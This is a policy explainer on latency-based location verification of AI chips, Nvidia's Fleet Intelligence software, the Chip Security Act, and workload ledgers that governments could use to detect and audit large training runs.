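Most proposals measure how long messages take to reach the chip and come back, rather than using GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center and can be faked.

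### Timing a reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how the check works. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took.

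Light in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2.

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is farther away than that.

Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is almost no help in locating it, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route and may have to wait in a queue. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356-millisecond reply could have come from up to 35,600 km away,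 so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

A stricter version of the formula uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The limit for a 10-millisecond reply then rises to 1,500 km. IAPS tried this with real network data and found that the check might often fail to confirm a chip's true location, perhaps more than half the time.

Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. A separate design document with the same title and no named authors, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that each server take about 20 measurements and use the shortest, which contains the least network delay. The servers would also time messages to each other over known distances, to show how the local network behaves. In most machines, an ordinary processor would have to relay the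 AI chip's messages, and the design requires that this processor be unable to sign them.

The document cites research that located computers in Europe with a median error below 100 km using 80 servers, and in the United States with similar precision using 450. Those tests used ordinary networked computers, not AI chips. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods in general.

That may be enough to establish which country a chip is in, but not which building. Two data centers 15 km apart differ by at most 0.15 milliseconds in round-trip time, and variation in network traffic or in the time the chip takes to sign its reply can easily hide a difference that small. Even the country can be uncertain near a border. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, a round-trip difference of one millisecond.

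*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a location check can be very precise when the server is very close to the chip, and a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would put the chip within 10 km of the server. But a government that could install a server next to a data center would already know the data center existed.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software measures delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based methods, which could mean errors of tens or hundreds of kilometres.

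Developers had already demonstrated a prototype on H100 chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls it successful but rudimentary. No published trial appears to measure how accurately the prototype or Nvidia's software locates an AI chip.

Nvidia's product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An open-source program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper chips, including the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to Nvidia's installation notes, only Blackwell and later chips can use it to prove their identity with a signature, so for an H100, officials would have to trust software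 running on a machine the owner controls.

The software was voluntary until Nvidia made it a condition of doing business with some customers. In early November 2026, the company began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips if they wanted to be official partners, who get preferential access to new chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On November 30, the day before its chief executive testified to Congress behind closed doors, Nvidia announced a requirement for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

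Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the power of 2.5 H100s, 100,000 chips would provide only a little over 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, as Epoch AI estimated it in May. The share should grow as the requirement takes effect, but Nvidia has not given a timetable. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize companies that do not comply.

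### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The March version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. Manufacturers would also have to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

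The bill would let the Commerce Department choose between timed checks and other methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and statements by the companies themselves as alternatives. If the department chose occasional inspections, it could comply with the law without any chip reporting its location.

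By December 4, 2026, the bill had the approvals it needed to go into the final version of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott gave the final approval on December 3, after House and Senate leaders had agreed, and that the bill had changed little. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking *or* inventory monitoring, so Commerce could apparently still choose between them.

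If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce could take until the end of December 2027 to impose the requirement. The March wording does not clearly apply to chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. A foreign data center that installed all its chips in 2027 might therefore never have to check their locations.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the deadline is too long and that "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. She says she has no legal experience, but her point about inspections doesn't require any. Surprise visits can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which three men linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly arranged for inspectors to see non-working replicas with false serial-number labels. Those replicas could not have passed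 a location check that required them to sign a challenge from a landmark server.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and asking the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 10% of an owner's chips had left the country, a request for 30 chips would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Officials could check a large stock of chips this way without trusting the network or the owner's software.

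### A live source for governments

Avellar and Grunewald describe the results of timed checks as close to real time, and the unsigned design would compare readings over hours or days before raising an alarm. The arrangements announced so far would give governments much less than that.

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips? | Those of specialist cloud companies outside the United States | Advanced chips that companies send abroad or move between or within foreign countries |
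| How often? | Not announced | Commerce would decide |
| Who holds the results? | The customer and Nvidia's cloud service, with BIS seeing them in an audit | Depends on the method, though manufacturers would report signs of diversion |
| Chips that stay in the United States? | No | No |

Business Standard quotes Nvidia as saying that customers are to use the software to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that the tool does not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the American government by default. An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted data would contact users directly. An audit could come months after a cluster started work, so governments could learn a chip's location late even if the check itself takes milliseconds.

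The bigger gap is that neither scheme covers Chinese-made chips or chips that stay in the United States, so neither would have registered the chips at Colossus or Abilene. A chip also has to be switched on and connected to respond. One that doesn't respond might be in a warehouse, behind a firewall, broken or smuggled.

IAPS also considers whether a regulator could use location checks to detect a large cluster that might be training a model, since many chips would reply from one area. It gives the American reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second as an example cutoff for cluster size, but says this use would be impractical if the location error were larger than several kilometres.

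Suppose a law required every advanced chip, at home and abroad, to answer a challenge once a day, and BIS kept a register of the building where each chip was supposed to be. If a company switched on 100,000 new chips in Texas, BIS would know within a day, probably before any large run began. The register would list the building, but the timed replies would confirm only that the chips were in roughly the right region. If the company moved the chips to an unregistered building 15 km away, the replies would probably look the same.

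### From location to activity

No chips had to move when Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from xAI in 2026, so a location check would have given the same results before and after. It would also give the same results whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Location checks can therefore help answer the first two questions, but not the last two unless a register also records the user.

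A chip could report more than its location. Nvidia's page on its GPU Health service lists power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and the condition of the links between chips as things the service tracks. An operator uses these figures to find faults, but an official could use them to estimate how much computation a cluster had done. For a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, the estimate would be about 10^26 operations. Data on traffic between the chips could help distinguish one job on all of them from 100 smaller ones. Unlike cloud records, such reports would also cover a company that owned its chips.

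The official would first need a reason to believe the figures. Nvidia describes its signatures as a check on the chip's integrity, and an operator could probably alter unsigned activity figures that passed through its own software. A trustworthy report would need a counter that signed its own readings, either inside the chip or in secure hardware attached to it. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposes such metering to detect violations without exposing sensitive data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* favours a device with stronger physical protection than today's chips have.

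Much of this is still at the research stage. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions whether secure areas inside chips can reliably prove what data a chip is processing, and how to make such proofs efficient enough for large clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to produce evidence of computing use that the operator cannot tamper with. The proposal does not assess whether the declared work complies with any rule, and it does not address undeclared chips.

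Even if the signed reports were perfect, a government would need a law requiring companies to send them and an agency able to read them. If 100,000 chips reported hourly, one cluster would produce 2.4 million reports a day. Software could add them up, but the total would not show which model the chips were working on. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to distinguish from serving customers. Officials would still have to ask the developer what the chips were doing, though they would know when to ask and could compare the reply with the total.

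### Objections from manufacturers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia has since required some customers to use its own location software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

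The complaint that the checks are untested is fairer, since nobody seems to have published accuracy results for AI chips. A poor network could make an honest owner look suspicious, and a falsely accused company could lose its supply of chips. The unsigned design addresses this by requiring a consistent pattern of suspicious readings before any action is taken. Commerce could also run a public trial, with chips in known locations and servers at various distances, before making timed checks compulsory.

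Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They expect manufacturers to run the servers, and even the upper figure is less than 3% of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for fiscal 2027.

Trade associations also warn that tracking could create new security weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, replies that a software update would only extend functions the chips already have. That is true of the hardware, but data centers normally block outside messages like those from the landmark servers. Owners would have to let these messages through their firewalls and manage the small risk that creates.

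### Foreign governments and security researchers

*A New Era for Nvidia's Chips* (2025), by the broker XTB, reports that Chinese authorities argue monitoring features could let the American government collect data, and that someone could hide remote controls in the code. XTB notes that these claims are unconfirmed. Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors or kill switches. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia's new location-tracking software can only observe, and that customers can inspect its code.

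Those assurances apply to the current software. Some supporters of location checks, including IAPS, also discuss chips that slow down or stop working if they cannot prove where they are, so a foreign buyer has some reason to worry about later versions. A technical compromise could keep a chip's exact location private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that would delay its replies as long as it could while still confirming that it was in a permitted region. That would satisfy an export inspector but would not help anyone find a training site.

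*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports. The requirement Nvidia announced provides for audits by BIS, not by the government of the country where the chips are. Sharing the results with host governments might make them more willing to accept the checks.

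Security researchers doubt that the method would withstand a determined and well-funded opponent, who might interfere with the timing, the landmark servers or the chip itself. IAPS accepts this and recommends a central register and more servers near high-risk areas to make deception harder. It expects the checks to deter companies that fear being caught, and compares them to a spam filter, which is useful even though some messages get past it. This argument is stronger for smuggling than for secret training runs. Catching some smuggled chips is worthwhile, but a government that relied on location checks to find every frontier cluster could be badly misled by a single state-backed site that evaded them.

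The secret key is a particular concern because the check assumes that only one chip can produce a given signature. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The tests were too small to show whether the method could tell apart the hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips in a frontier data center.

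## Workload ledgers that would report the runs themselves

A developer's job logs show what a chip is working on, which proof of the chip's location does not. A workload ledger would turn those logs into a standard record of every job, which outsiders could check.

Dean and Larsen (2026) published a design for such a ledger in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on November 17. They want developers to move computation away from making models more capable and towards serving customers and safety research, and they designed the ledger to verify the move. Although it is not meant to locate training runs, it would also hold much of what a government needs to know about a run. In a blog version of the text, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors,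 by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

### What an entry would contain

Every entry would give the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip, the time window and the user. The other fields would depend on the type of work. A research entry would list the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent, if any, that started the job. An inference entry would give the model and the number of tokens it processed. It would also include the transcript, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the customer's data. Monitoring entries would cover models that check other jobs for misuse.

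The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would decide whether each job helps make models more capable. Work that improves both capability and safety would count as capabilities research. The company would also estimate how much of its capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

The public would see only the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes about two-thirds of a company's computation before the shift and a fifth afterwards. Each report would also explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

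### How a new run would appear

Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100s and updates its ledger daily. On September 1 it moves 100,000 of them from experiments to a new 29-day training run. The table groups the smaller entries together.

| Work | User | Model | Code or data | Chip-hours, August 31 | Chip-hours, September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: one new job | Head of pre-training | No field | New training script and web text | 0 | 2,400,000 |
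| Research: experiments | Many researchers | No field | Various | 2,880,000 | 480,000 |
| Serving customers | Customers' access keys | Current model | Tokens | 1,440,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Monitoring | Safeguards team | Misuse detector | Tokens | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Idle (estimate) | – | – | – | 336,000 | 336,000 |

An official who opened the ledger on September 2 would see that one job had occupied 100,000 chips for a whole day. The run would then be about 3.5% of the way to 10^26 FLOP, so the official would have plenty of time to ask about it.

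The published totals would not reveal the run, because experiments and final training runs both count as capabilities research, which took 60% of the computation on both days. If the company had taken the chips from customers instead, that share would have jumped, but a large batch of experiments would have caused the same jump.

Daily updates are important because, if the company wrote an entry only when a job ended, a job that ran for a month without a restart would first appear a month late. A fortnightly list of large jobs would reveal a run between one day and two weeks after it started, plus the time the company needed to prepare the list. That is soon enough to catch a 29-day run in progress, but a 6-day run could already be over.

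Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognize. Dean and Larsen count the model's attempts at tasks as internal inference, so a single run would be split between research and inference entries. The links between jobs should allow an auditor to reconstruct the run, but someone who looked only at the research entries could badly underestimate its size.

### Fields to add for a government

The entries have no field for the site. A government would need the address of each building where the job ran and, if the developer rented the chips, the name of the cloud provider.

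The time window already gives the start of each job, but a run that restarts after a failure may consist of many jobs. Research entries also have no field for the model. If every job that contributed to a model carried the same identifying code, an official could total the model's computation and find its first large job.

A ledger records work that has already happened, so it cannot give advance notice of a run unless the company also enters planned jobs, with their expected size and start date.

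Chip-hours measure computation only approximately. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the network and software around them. At 20% of peak speed, the run in the table would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP instead of 29. A ledger field for measured utilization would help account for these differences.

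Someone would also have to send this information to officials, because the proposal provides only for an auditor and a public report. Independent evaluators inside the companies could be a faster route. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that groups such as the testing organization METR should have the same kind of ongoing access as employees, including to training processes. OpenAI has since announced some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. An evaluator who could read the ledger would know about a run within a day, but would need permission or a legal duty to tell the government.

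### Checking that the ledger is true and complete

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using any others. He considers both checks necessary, or at least highly desirable, for any rule requiring approval before a training run.

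The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of computation among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), partly because they consider states determined to cheat. They draw on 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification that could each, in principle, provide separate evidence of compliance.

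| Layer | What it could check in a ledger | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Whether the chips' own records match the entries | Some features are common, but the full method has unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared job | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors and re-running | Whether samples of work are reproducible and the total fits the power used | Needs sensors, secure clusters and better tests |
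| Whistleblower programs | Whether staff know of false or missing entries | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree with the ledger | Fairly simple, with precedents |
| Intelligence | Whether there are undeclared jobs or sites | Has precedents, but outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

To re-run a sample, an auditor would start from a saved checkpoint and repeat a short stretch of training on a separate, trusted cluster with the declared code and data. If the result matched the developer's next checkpoint, that stretch probably happened as described. Baker and colleagues want better tests to detect code and data designed to fool this method. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and the auditor would compare it with what the declared job should produce. Signed reports from the chips could eventually supply another total.

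A power meter is a simpler check on completeness. The 200,000 H100s in the example would draw about 260 megawatts. If the ledger left out the new run, its entries would account for only half of that, and the auditor would ask what used the rest. If the company instead recorded the run as serving customers, the totals would still match, and the auditor would have to re-run the recorded work, examine network data or hear from an engineer willing to talk to detect the false entry.

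Random samples can catch mislabelled work too. If 5% of the chip-hours recorded outside capabilities research were mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects weighted by size would have about a 79% chance of including some of them. But sampling the ledger cannot catch work that was never entered in it.

Invoices from cloud providers would help auditors check that a ledger is complete, because the provider counts the same chip-hours independently. The public cannot make this comparison. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) found that Anthropic's share-sale filing omits how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An auditor would need the invoices themselves. Officials would need outside sources, such as satellite images or chip sales records, to find a site that the company had left out altogether.

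Baker and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was still recommending work on these technologies, including test facilities, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data center.

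A government checking a company under its own laws has an easier task. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. Auditors can visit the site, read the original logs and interview the engineers, and lying to them could be an offence. Dean and Larsen propose that companies first make the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and that the disclosures then move to financial filings or a regulation with stronger penalties. They admit that executives could still lie, but expect a chief executive who faced real liability to check the figures carefully before publishing them.

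### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They believe additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. The 6% figure therefore depends on companies accepting those measures and auditors applying them well.

An error of 6% may be acceptable for checking how a company divides its computation overall, but it is large enough to hide a training run. If the whole error were undeclared training, the developer with 200,000 H100s could be using 12,000 of them for it, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about eight months. A developer with a million H100s could be using 60,000, enough to perform the same number of operations in seven weeks.

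### Related proposals

The Institute for Progress wants developers to publish how they divide their computation between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. These categories are better for finding runs than Dean and Larsen's, which mix pre-training with experiments. A sudden rise in pre-training would suggest that a new run had begun, but not where. However, the institute recommends against a legal duty to publish, so a developer could decline. It also suggests placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the companies to learn about major research projects. Officials could then learn of a run sooner than they would from any publication.

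DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework in October that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials could learn from these disclosures that progress is about to speed up, but not where a model was being trained, unless the disclosures also covered individual jobs and sites.

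The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Institute for Progress. Representative Trahan's rewrite would require audits, as well as disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. She may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

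An audit under the new version might involve job records, since without them an auditor could hardly judge how much research AI systems were doing. But neither the July reporting duties nor the reported additions include a notice that a training run has begun. Congress could add one to the confidential reports without creating a new agency or a public register.

### Secrecy, cost and disputed categories

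Dean and Larsen's entries would reveal which code and datasets a developer uses and which employees run its largest jobs, which would be useful to a competitor even without the code itself. The Institute for Progress considers the commercial risks of publishing company totals manageable and thinks the public interest outweighs them, but it makes an exception for details of cutting-edge breakthroughs. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to workloads that use thousands of chips for several months.

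Logging should cost little for a company that already tracks its jobs. Classification and auditing would cost more. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 work out at about $2 per H100-hour, so re-running 1% of a 69-million-hour run would cost roughly $1.4 million. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run that share of a 100,000-H100 run as it proceeded, if it worked equally efficiently. Building and guarding the cluster would cost extra, as would installing sensors and network taps.

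Companies and auditors would often disagree about what counts as capabilities research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and the company will always know more about it than the regulator. The paper suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, so that competitors would benefit from any capabilities work done under that label. But a company might then keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful.

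Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, and they call for standards that companies and countries can apply consistently. A government that only wanted to find large runs could avoid much of the dispute over how to categorize jobs, because a job on 100,000 chips is worth asking about whether or not the company calls it safety research. The job's size, model and site would matter more than its category. Officials would still need firm rules on which jobs belong to the same model.

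A ledger that also listed sites and planned jobs would be even more sensitive than the files BIS proposed to keep, because a thief would also get the names of the people in charge and many customers' conversations. It would be safest for the developer to keep the full ledger and let auditors examine it on the premises. Officials would receive only a short notice of each large run, with the developer's name, the site, the number of chips, the start date and the expected computation. The American proposal of 2024 could have collected the same facts every quarter, but a notice generated from a ledger could arrive the next day.
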